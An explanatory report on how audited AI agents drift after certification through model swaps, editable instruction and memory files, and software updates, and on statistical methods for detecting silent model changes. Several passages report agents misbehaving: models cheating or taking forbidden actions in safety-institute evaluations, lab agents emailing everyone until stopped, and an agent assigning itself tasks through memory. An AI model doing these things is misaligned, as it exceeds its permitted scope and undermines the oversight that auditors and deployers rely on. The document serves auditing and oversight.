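# How AI agents change after an audit: model swaps, prompt edits and persistent memory

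## What does an audit of a bounded AI agent certify?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model produces text, and the software treats some of that text as commands to do things such as search a database or send an email. The software runs each command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

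Before a company gives an agent a budget or access to its customers, it may want an auditor to examine the agent. In a point-in-time audit, the auditor looks at the agent as it stands on one date and reports what it consists of and how it behaved in tests. The agent keeps running after the audit, and people keep working on it. Post-audit drift is any later change that makes the agent behave differently from what the auditor certified. How much the agent can drift depends on its parts and who has access to each of them.

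### The parts of an agent

The model usually runs on the computers of the company that offers it, the provider. The deployer, who sets up the agent, picks a model by name and exchanges text with it through the provider's interface, but never holds a copy. Only the provider controls what runs under that name, so it can change how it serves the same model (version drift) or substitute a different model (product drift).

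The system prompt is the text that comes before every conversation or task, and the deployer normally writes it. Instruction files are separate text files that the agent loads as standing instructions and can often edit. Some describe the agent's role and limits, while others, known as skill files, describe how to do a particular kind of work.

Tools are the functions that the model can call, and permissions limit what each one can do. Both are easily confused with text about tools. OpenClaw is a widely used open-source agent program, and its documentation page *Agent workspace* states that the section on tools in its main instruction file is only guidance and doesn't affect which tools exist. An agent that can send email can therefore still do so after a line about email is deleted from that file.

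Persistent memory is the set of notes, lessons or past episodes that the software stores and feeds back to the model in later sessions. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so anything an agent "learns" in use must be stored there.

Another program, the harness or runtime, connects these parts. It assembles the prompt, executes the commands and decides when a run is over. If the provider also hosts the harness, the deployer doesn't control its updates. Anthropic offers such a service, and in *The evolution of agentic surfaces* it advertises as a benefit that "the harness evolves alongside the model". This is convenient for the deployer, but it means the harness can change after an auditor has examined it.

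The same service records much of what an auditor needs to identify an agent, but not all of it. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes an agent as a numbered bundle of model, system prompt, tools, connections to outside services and skills. Any update that changes the bundle creates a new version, and the deployer can list all versions. But the deployer can also override the model, prompt or tools for a single session without creating a new version. The bundle also excludes memory, which the deployer attaches when a session starts, so version 7 of an agent can run with an empty memory or with a year of accumulated notes.

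According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, an agent on that service can write to an attached memory store unless the deployer makes it read-only, and the service saves a dated version for every change, along with the session that made it. The service may delete older versions after 30 days, though it always keeps the recent versions of a note still in use. An auditor who returns after six months may therefore find the current notes but only part of their history, unless somebody exported the older versions before the service deleted them.

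### How identity and memory files reach the model

OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is the best-documented example of an agent that carries its own instructions. It runs on the user's own machine and connects a model to chat apps, email, files and a command line. Pirch and colleagues describe it and similar agents as one algorithm with two loops. In the outer loop, which never ends, the program waits for an event, such as a message or a scheduled trigger, and then builds a system prompt from the agent's identity, relevant memories, descriptions of tools and skills, and the state of the session. In the inner loop, the model produces a step, and the program executes any tool call and appends the result. This repeats until the model signals completion or the run reaches a maximum number of steps. The program then sends its answer and waits for the next event.

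The files come in at the prompt-building stage. On the first turn of a new session, as OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* describes it, the program copies the contents of several files from the agent's workspace into the system prompt:

- AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions.
- SOUL.md holds persona, tone and boundaries.
- IDENTITY.md and USER.md hold the agent's name and the user's preferences.
- MEMORY.md, if it exists, holds long-term notes.

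The text of these files is in the prompt before the model produces its first word, so the model does not choose whether to read them. Skill files are only listed in the prompt, and the model opens one when a task seems to call for it.

An auditor therefore can't keep one fixed text on file as "the system prompt", because the program composes it afresh from files, settings and live facts. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, add-ons from model providers can also replace certain named sections, and a small program called a hook can swap SOUL.md for another persona before the model sees it. By default, the program cuts off any file at 20,000 characters and all of them together at 60,000, with a notice that something is missing. A rule can thus be missing from the prompt while remaining unchanged in the file on disk. Helper agents that the main agent starts receive only AGENTS.md, so a boundary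 written only in SOUL.md never reaches them.

The user can edit these files with any text editor, and the agent can edit them too, as the design encourages. The starter text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", and it includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change. That request is only a sentence in the file, so if the agent fails to report an edit, the evidence is whatever the file system or a version-control program such as Git has kept. OpenClaw recommends Git but doesn't require it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) treats this self-editing as central to the design, in which files go into the model's context at the start of a session, some of the model's actions rewrite them, and the rewritten files go into the next session.

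Agents sometimes write to memory when no user is talking to them about it. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it runs a silent turn in which the model saves notes. A scheduled background process named "dreaming" then scores recent material and promotes some of it into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes both as on by default, with a filter that keeps out material from untrusted sources and a diary file for human review. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a first version of background memory curation, also called "dreaming", in April 2025.

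Other designs place tighter limits on which files the agent can write. In Hermes Agent, a similar program from the company Nous Research, the user writes SOUL.md and the agent writes only the memory files, and the user can require approval before each save. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* also explains that the program takes a frozen copy of memory at the start of each session, so a note saved during one session enters the system prompt only in the next. An auditor who runs every test in one fresh session and then resets the agent therefore tests the effect of the existing files, but not of anything the agent writes to memory.

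### Bounded and open-ended agents

A bounded agent is set up to reach a limited target with capped time, money and permissions, and then stop. An open-ended agent has no target at which it stops, and keeps looking for more to do or gain. These definitions are deliberately based on features that an outsider can look for in settings and logs, rather than on what the model wants, if it wants anything.

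A bounded agent has a target level, at which it has nothing left to do and more would not count as better. It has a stopping condition that ends the run when it reaches the target, and limits on its spending and running time. It doesn't start its own tasks, so every run traces back to a request or a schedule that a person created. An open-ended agent, by contrast, can use money or time left over from one task for another.

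An agent can wait in an endless outer loop without being open-ended, just as a lift does. It can also wake itself regularly and still be bounded. The standard setup in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* creates one job, called "Proactive check", which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. If the agent wakes, finds nothing on its list and goes back to waiting, it is still doing what a person scheduled. But the agent can update that job's notes during a run, and once it writes new items there for itself to pursue, the fourth feature is in doubt.

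Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, has examples from both sides of this line. When an email connection crashed, the lab's agents logged in again and updated their settings at 3 a.m. without being asked. They started this work themselves, but it served a function they already had. Another agent began by sending introductory emails to everyone in the lab until somebody told it to stop, which looks more like open-endedness. These are informal anecdotes, partly in the agents' own words, about agents whose owners wanted to see what they would build, so they don't show how often a bounded agent crosses the line.

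An auditor also needs to know what enforces each bound. A limit in a prompt or an instruction file depends on how the model interprets it, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override such guidance. A limit in the software works whatever the model produces. In OpenClaw, for example, tool policy, sandboxes (closed-off areas of the computer) and approval steps control what runs, while memory "does not enforce policy".

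### A restocking agent

A hypothetical wholesaler sets up an agent to keep 40 products in stock, with between 200 and 400 units of each. The agent may spend up to $50,000 a month and may not create tasks for itself. The wholesaler's scheduler starts it once a night and ends the run after 20 minutes. The agent reads the stock levels, orders whatever has fallen below 200, and stops. Its success is easy to check because total stock should be between 8,000 and 16,000 units, and no product should go above 400.

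Suppose the wholesaler runs the agent on its own server, using software like OpenClaw. The certified configuration is the model, settings, instructions, tools, permissions and memory that the auditor examined. For this agent, the configuration is as follows.

| Item | As certified | Who can alter it | Does a change leave a visible trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated model name | Provider; deployer, by choosing another name | A new name does; a change behind the same name may not |
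| Agent software and settings | One release, with its settings | Developers, through updates; deployer | Release number and notes; a new default may leave the settings file unchanged |
| System prompt | Keep 40 products at 200–400 units, then stop | Deployer; the software that assembles it | Only if somebody keeps copies of the assembled text |
| Instruction file | Supplier rules and ordering routine | Deployer, staff, the agent | Only with version control, or if the agent reports the edit |
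| Tools and permissions | Stock database (read only); ordering tool with a 50,000-dollar monthly limit; no scheduling tool | Deployer; updates that change defaults | Deliberate edits do; changed defaults appear in release notes |
| Persistent memory | Notes on suppliers and past orders | The agent on every run; staff; background consolidation | The file changes; its history survives only if somebody saves it |

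The bounds in this table differ in strength. The ordering tool enforces the monthly limit, so as long as nobody alters the tool, the agent cannot spend 60,000 dollars, whatever happens to its model, prompt or memory. The band of 200 to 400 units is only a sentence in the prompt. If the agent stopped following that sentence, it could accumulate 3,000 units of one product and stay within budget. The ban on self-made tasks falls between these two in strength. The agent has no scheduling tool, but it can write "check whether a bulk discount is available" into its memory and read that note the following night.

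### Configuration and behaviour

An audit report on this agent could certify either its configuration or its behaviour under test. To certify the configuration, the report would list the items that made up the agent on a given date, and anyone with access could later check the agent against that list item by item. To certify behaviour, it would state that the agent kept within its limits in a sample of trials.

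If the auditor simulates 200 nights and no product ever exceeds 400 units, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a breach on any one night is at most about 1.5 per cent. That limit still allows about five breaches in a year of nightly runs. The calculation also assumes that the real nights resemble the simulated ones and that the agent on night 300 is the same as the one tested, but drift breaks this second assumption.

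Neither statement implies the other. If an employee corrects a supplier's phone number in the instruction file, the configuration no longer matches the certificate, but the agent will very probably order as before. The agent's behaviour can also change while every item stays the same, because the night's circumstances differ from anything in the tests, such as when a supplier goes bankrupt or demand triples. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill file can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding context.

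Both can lapse without anyone intending it, perhaps most plainly through ordinary software updates. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Memory overview* described dreaming, a process that rewrites long-term memory, as off unless the user switched it on. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the notes to a later release, lists "default-on dreaming" among its changes. An installation that had left this setting blank would therefore start dreaming after the update. Permissions can widen the same way. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* warns people who run several agents on one installation that, if they have left out the access settings, agents with the relevant tools can now read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users. In both cases, an auditor who compared the wholesaler's settings file before and after the update would find no difference, so the record has to contain the values in force,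 including defaults.

The model can also change in this unplanned way. If a configuration names a model without naming its provider, and the default provider has withdrawn the default model, OpenClaw switches to the first model in its list instead of halting. This is convenient for the wholesaler's staff, since the shelves stay full, but it changes the model, which is the most important row of the table for the auditor.

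Memory raises a harder problem because it is supposed to change. If the certificate covers the exact contents of the restocking agent's notes, it lapses on the first night, when the agent records that one supplier delivers late. The deployer could make the memory read-only, but then the agent would keep ordering from the late supplier. Or the auditor could certify a rule about what may enter memory and test the agent with many sets of notes, including some that a year of nightly runs might produce. That takes more work than testing only the current notes, and the auditor needs some idea of what a year of notes would look like.

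## How does the model behind an agent change after the audit?

The restocking agent's certificate names one dated model. The wholesaler can keep requesting that model every night, but the provider decides which model responds and how long it stays available. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) audited models from four providers for bias in September 2025 and repeated the same questions a year later. By then, two of the providers had retired their models, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third model from the access route used in the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still responded under its old name, and its pattern of answers had shifted.

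The three disappearances are product drift, because the old name no longer leads to the audited model. The shift in GPT-4.1 looks like version drift, provided OpenAI was serving the same model. The distinction matters to an auditor because providers give dates for product drift but seldom for version drift, as Facchini found from their own documents.

### Names that lead to a new model

An alias is a general name that the provider points at whichever model it currently recommends. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. An agent using that alias therefore switched models twice in four months without its deployer changing any settings.

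Google offers two weeks' notice by email before such a switch. But on 20 July 2026 the company clarified that this applies to breaking changes, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation. Breaking changes are normally those that make existing software fail. Switching to a model that orders 450 units where the old one stopped at 400 would not be a breaking change in that sense. Mistral, a French provider, warns users of its aliases that they can receive changes without notice.

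The usual protection is a pinned snapshot, but it isn't always obvious which names are pinned. Anthropic's older snapshot names include a date, and claude-opus-4-5 is a short form of one of these dated names. From the 4.6 generation onwards, the snapshot itself has an undated name. Software can also undo the deployer's choice. When a user updates Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to version 2.1.257 or later, the program changes a saved "claude-fable-5" in the user's own settings to the alias "fable". Anthropic notes that the startup screen shows "(auto-updated)" once, and that the program does not change project or centrally managed settings.

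A provider can redirect requests to a different model even when the model name includes a version number. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began sending all requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all requests for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If an auditor had certified an agent on gemini-3.7-flash in September, the same agent would have been running on Gemini 3.8 Flash by mid-October.

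At Anthropic, by contrast, requests to a retired model fail with an error, according to its *Model deprecations*. This is worse for the wholesaler that night because the agent orders nothing, but somebody will notice the empty shelves and ask why. After a redirect, an unaudited model does the ordering and the shelves stay full, so the change is easier to miss. The deployer's own software can also turn a failed request into a redirect, as OpenClaw does when it falls back to another model in its list.

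### Retirement and the notice before it

Facchini also read the documentation, policies and terms of the five providers in the study and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model. The minimum notice they state before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months. The table compares these stated minimums with the notice customers received, and includes some more recent retirements taken from the providers' pages.

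| Provider or host | Minimum notice stated | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months; GPT-5 and o3: 6 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3½ months; Gemini 3.7 Flash: redirected on the date of the changelog entry |
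| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: a removal date only |

Facchini could compare the notice promised with the notice given for two models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411. In both cases, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, although its policy is to give six months' notice unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave no reason for the shorter notice.

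Two cases are too few to conclude that providers usually break these promises, and the current pages are more reassuring. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, and every retirement on Anthropic's list came at least 60 days after the announcement. The bigger problem is that even a provider that keeps its promise may retire a model before the audit certificate expires, since a certificate may be meant to last a year and the model can be retired two months after an announcement.

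Anthropic comes closest to a year's assurance. It publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, usually one year after release, so Claude Fable 5.2 should last until at least 9 November 2027. But these dates are in documentation, which a provider can rewrite. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in August 2026 Google removed the shutdown dates for the main 2.5 models altogether. That edit helped customers, and another could hurt them. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or promised to announce changes to one, and every contract reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. (These were public terms, so large customers may have negotiated better ones.)

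When the model changes also depends on who hosts it. Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party log, lists standard GPT-4o deployments on Microsoft's Azure platform as upgrading automatically from 9 March 2026. OpenAI plans to serve two dated GPT-4o snapshots until January 2027, so two companies with the same model on their certificates could lose it ten months apart.

Provider-hosted agents can change even faster. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new edition of Antigravity, an agent that runs on Google's servers, and scheduled the old edition to shut down 18 days later. The new edition has different built-in tools for editing files, so a deployer who moved to it also changed the tools row of the certified configuration.

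Once a model is retired, auditors can also no longer run it alongside its replacement, so the notice period is their last chance to compare the two. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of its policy. Access can narrow before retirement. Since September 2026, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, so an outside auditor without such an account would have to work through the deployer's account.

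### Moving to the replacement

Once a provider sets a shutdown date, the deployer has to choose another model. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna and advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, latency and cost. This is sensible advice for keeping a product working, but for the restocking agent, requests from ordinary nights might never show whether the new model stays within the 400-unit limit when a supplier offers a large discount.

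OpenAI now also lets customers use its coding agent, Codex, to carry out the migration. It publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable form, so the wholesaler could have a script check the date every night before the agent starts. This is more dependable than relying on someone to read the emails.

A deployer can't carry some settings over to a newer model. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words, and an auditor may well have tested an agent at a low value. Anthropic's newer models reject any non-default temperature, and Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its interface. Google deprecated it in July. A deployer who moves from an older model to one of these therefore changes the model and the sampling settings together, and can't easily tell which caused a difference in behaviour.

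Test tools can also be discontinued. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its evaluation dashboard, so auditors who kept their tests there had to move them before repeating them.

Many deployers switch models without pressure from the provider, because a newer model is cheaper or better at the task. To an auditor, this is the same change as a forced migration, except that the deployer knows the date in advance and can keep the old model running until somebody has tested the new one.

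### Changes behind an unchanged name

The provider can also keep a model and change the systems around it. Anthropic keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, fixed for each model name, but it can update the router that directs requests to servers, the safety classifiers that screen them, and the logic that picks each word. It warns that these updates can cause minor differences in behaviour. According to Facchini, OpenAI also states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output.

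Claude Fable 5 went through several such changes in its first month. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes a classifier that weakened the answers to flagged requests without any signal that a developer could log. Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had reversed the policy by 10 June. Anthropic then began openly sending flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a machine-readable reason.

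On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The weights were the same when access resumed, but Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier in the meantime. It warned that the classifier might also flag "benign requests" during routine coding and debugging (quoted in Search Engine Journal).

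An audit on 9 June and another on 2 July would therefore have examined the same weights inside two different services. Version drift and product drift are also harder to separate here than their definitions suggest. Adding a classifier is version drift, but whenever the classifier blocks a request, another model answers it, so two models can produce different steps of a single run. A restocking agent would probably trigger a cybersecurity or biology classifier very rarely, while an agent that debugs code might do so every day.

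Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a different context length, affecting 16 per cent of that model's requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting. An outside auditor who tested when few requests were affected would have been even less likely to detect it.

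OpenAI's GPT-4o changed while its name stayed the same. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more flattering, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. That August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Willison pointed out that losing the model without warning could be unpleasant for people who relied on it for personal advice. OpenAI (2026) says that it brought GPT-4o back after some paying users asked for more time, and then announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API throughout, so these episodes are a poorer guide to business agents than to chatbots.

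How much a model drifts seems to depend heavily on what one measures. Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and, according to Facchini's summary, found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. But Chen, Kirshner and colleagues later tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions and found an early and a late version largely consistent.

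### The same question, a year apart

Facchini's measurements of GPT-4.1 are the most careful attempt here to check whether a pinned model stays the same. Each call gave the model a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, with the founder's name and university, and asked whether to invest and how much. The founders differed in gender, origin (signalled by 36 names) and education. Half had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and half a less prestigious university in the same countries. The study gave each model all 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

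Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026, and 18 and 19 October 2026. The last round added more models and five pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 calls over 13 months. The comparison over time used prompts that were identical character for character.

The main effect was that GPT-4.1 offered more money to founders from elite universities. Facchini expresses the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over the year, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. A smaller premium for founders with French names disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects in the audit gave F(9, 35) = 3.29 and p = 0.005, which means that if nothing had changed, a shift at least this large would occur in about one of 200 repetitions. Five weeks later the main effect was 0.38, almost the same as in September.

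The pattern as a whole probably changed, but it's hard to say which part. When Facchini treats the 36 names as the sample, rather than the thousands of calls, and corrects for having tested nine effects, no single effect remains statistically significant. The corrected p-value for the fall in the main effect is 0.585.

The first round also did not log which model the provider reported using, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back that far, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers is the code that requested them. Facchini can't distinguish a change in how the model was served from an unannounced switch to a different model, and developed the hypotheses about drift only after collecting the data from the first two rounds.

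Repeat tests of other models five weeks apart make the GPT-4.1 result harder to interpret. Of the four others that kept their names, two showed no change that survived correction. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passed the stricter test that GPT-4.1's one-year change had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 0.34 to 0.17, but that change failed the stricter test, and the same model had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Some models may therefore vary as much in five weeks, or even within a single run, as GPT-4.1 did in a year. With only one repeat per model, Facchini can't estimate this normal variation, so the September-to-September comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

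The evidence for product drift is firmer. All four successor models differed from their predecessors in the joint test, although for three of the pairs the two measurements were also a year apart. The clearest change was in DeepSeek's models. Among founders who received funding, the elite advantage shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who had kept only the old measure, the amount per funded founder, would have reported that the bias had shrunk. An auditor could miss a similar change in the restocking agent if a new model kept every product below 400 units but began ordering from suppliers that the wholesaler had never approved.

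The experiment used separate calls without a system prompt, tools or memory, so it didn't measure an agent at work. A small shift in a recommended sum is weak evidence of whether a model will respect a stock limit. Over the many linked calls of an agent's run, small differences between models could add up, or the agent could correct them along the way, and this experiment can't show which would happen.

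### What a swap can do to rule-breaking

Tests of rule-breaking come closer to what an agent's auditor needs to know. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tasks, a model had to find a hidden string in a simulated system while following stated rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1 per cent.

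CyberScoop reports that AISI found a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers suspected training and alignment techniques were responsible. A deployer therefore can't tell from capability benchmarks whether a replacement model will follow rules better or worse than the old one. When Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash to a new model, anyone who had tested how well an agent kept its rules on the old model had no such result for the new one.

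The Decoder's figure of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 comes from cybersecurity tasks, so it does not imply that a restocking agent on that model would break its rules one night in seven. The risk from a swap also depends on how the deployer enforces each limit. The ordering tool enforces the monthly cap for any model, but each new model may treat the band of 200 to 400 units differently. The auditor recorded 200 nights without a breach on the old model. If the wholesaler switches to a model that follows rules more reliably, the chance of a breach may well fall, but the auditor can no longer use those nights to put a ceiling of 1.5 per cent on it.

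## Can an outsider detect that the model has changed?

The wholesaler's auditor would have little reason to repeat the 200 simulated nights if it were certain that the provider was still serving the audited model. But when a provider changes a model without changing its name, the only sign the deployer usually sees is slightly different text. An outsider can detect very small changes for a few dollars a year by sending the same requests on two dates, as long as the interface exposes the right data and the provider isn't hiding the change. Finding out what changed, or whether it matters for the agent, is much harder.

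The easiest check would be a label from the provider. OpenAI's older interface returns a field called system_fingerprint, which the company says identifies the configuration behind each response. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these labels over two months, always with the same prompt, settings and account. The most stable of the six model names, a dated GPT-4o snapshot, still returned 37 different labels, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. A certificate tied to such a label would lapse almost at once, and OpenAI doesn't document what a new label means. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, so an auditor has to look at what the model produces.

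### Two batches of replies

With fixed settings, a language model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. Call these probabilities P on the audit date and Q today. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines the auditor's task as deciding whether P = Q or P ≠ Q from a batch of replies drawn from each. The auditor fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5 per cent. At that rate, a better test has more power, meaning a higher chance of detecting a real change, and needs fewer replies.

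The auditor has to save the first batch before the provider retires the model, unless the weights are public and the auditor can run a copy.

Comparing one saved reply with a new one wouldn't show whether the model has changed, because replies vary even when nothing has changed. Some of the variation is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the software draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from the model's probabilities. Replies also differ at temperature zero, where the model should always produce its most probable token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at that setting produced 80 different outputs.

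In work that Willison quotes, Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of this remaining variation to server load. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of that batch can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the reply builds on that token. Other customers' traffic can therefore change what the restocking agent writes, even if nobody has changed the model.

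### Comparing the text

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) turns each reply into a number, such as its word count or a sentiment score, and compares the numbers from two periods with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40 per cent of September's replies and 55 per cent of December's are under 100 words, the statistic is at least 0.15.

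They tried this on invented reviews, news stories and tweets written by five OpenAI models. Word count and sentiment separated the models well, but a readability score sometimes did not. They also mixed texts from two models and measured how unlikely each text was according to an older model, GPT-2. With 22,000 texts per batch, the test detected a difference of four or five percentage points in the mixture but missed a difference of one point. The method needs only text, but it needs a lot, and it was tested on different models rather than on small updates to one model.

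Gao and colleagues compare the replies themselves, in two batches from different dates. Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, so "order 200 units" and "order 250 units" score two if each word is a token. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average score within the first batch, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the batches. If replies from the same date match at 30 positions on average and replies from different dates match at 26, the statistic is 30 + 30 − 52 = 8. It should be close to zero if nothing has changed.

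With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, this test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money) and watermarking. It also detected fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, more than half the time after 42 steps. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve models) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

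Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, run a similar comparison every few hours, with 800 short requests each time. They convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure the distances between these lists. In controlled trials, a new model version or quantisation set off an alarm at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

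*AgentProv* (2026) applies the two-sample test to tool calls by comparing which of several equivalent tools a model chooses. An auditor could run such a test on the restocking agent's own tools, but a steady preference between two ordering tools wouldn't show that the agent still follows the 400-unit limit.

### Watching a few tokens

Some interfaces also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the leading candidates for each token, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and repeat this several times on each date. To compare two dates, they average each candidate token's log probability on each date and take the absolute difference between the two averages. Their statistic, S, is the mean of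 these differences over all candidate tokens.

To decide whether S is too large to be chance, they use a permutation test. Suppose an auditor follows only one token and takes four readings at each date:

- September: −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 (average −0.505)
- December: −0.55, −0.53, −0.56, −0.54 (average −0.545)

The difference is 0.04. If the model hadn't changed, the dates would be arbitrary labels, and any split of the eight readings into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only two of the 70 possible splits give a difference of 0.04 or more, the actual split and the same one with the dates swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, and an auditor working at the 5 per cent level would report a change.

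If the last December reading had been −0.50, ten of the 70 splits would match or exceed the observed difference. The p-value would be 0.14, and the auditor would not report a change. In so small a sample, one overlapping reading can reverse the result. With ten readings per date there are 184,756 splits, so a program tries a random selection of them.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to see how small a change each method can detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them for 1 to 512 steps, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas model equality testing needed half the weights to be deleted. A form of fine-tuning that changes the weights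 far less was hard to detect with any method.

Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a method that needs only text. They search for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are practically tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, if one token is clearly the most likely, the model keeps returning it after a small change. If tokens are tied, the model alternates between them, and a slight change can make it return the same one every time. The paper shows that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for prompts with one clearly most likely token, while for tied prompts it grows without limit for almost any change to the model.

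To find border inputs, the auditor sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. Later the auditor samples them again and compares the token frequencies. If two tokens are equally likely and the auditor takes only three new samples, all three will agree a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed, so one prompt isn't enough, and Chauvin and colleagues averaged over five.

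The table compares the methods on TinyChange. AUC is the probability that a changed model produces a larger statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Statistic | Access needed | Yearly cost | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Matching tokens within and between batches | Text | $146 | 0.670 |
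| 100 algebra questions | Average change in accuracy per question | Text | $332 | 0.878 |
| Log-probability tracking | Average change in log probability per token | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Border inputs | Average change in token frequencies | Text at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.9 |

The last row comes from a later round with nine models and some smaller changes, in which border inputs reached 0.87 on a single step of fine-tuning. The confidence intervals for the algebra questions and log-probability tracking overlap, so those two methods differ most clearly in price. Keeping such a log for GPT-4.1 between the two Septembers would have cost Facchini about 14 cents and could have shown whether and when the served model changed.

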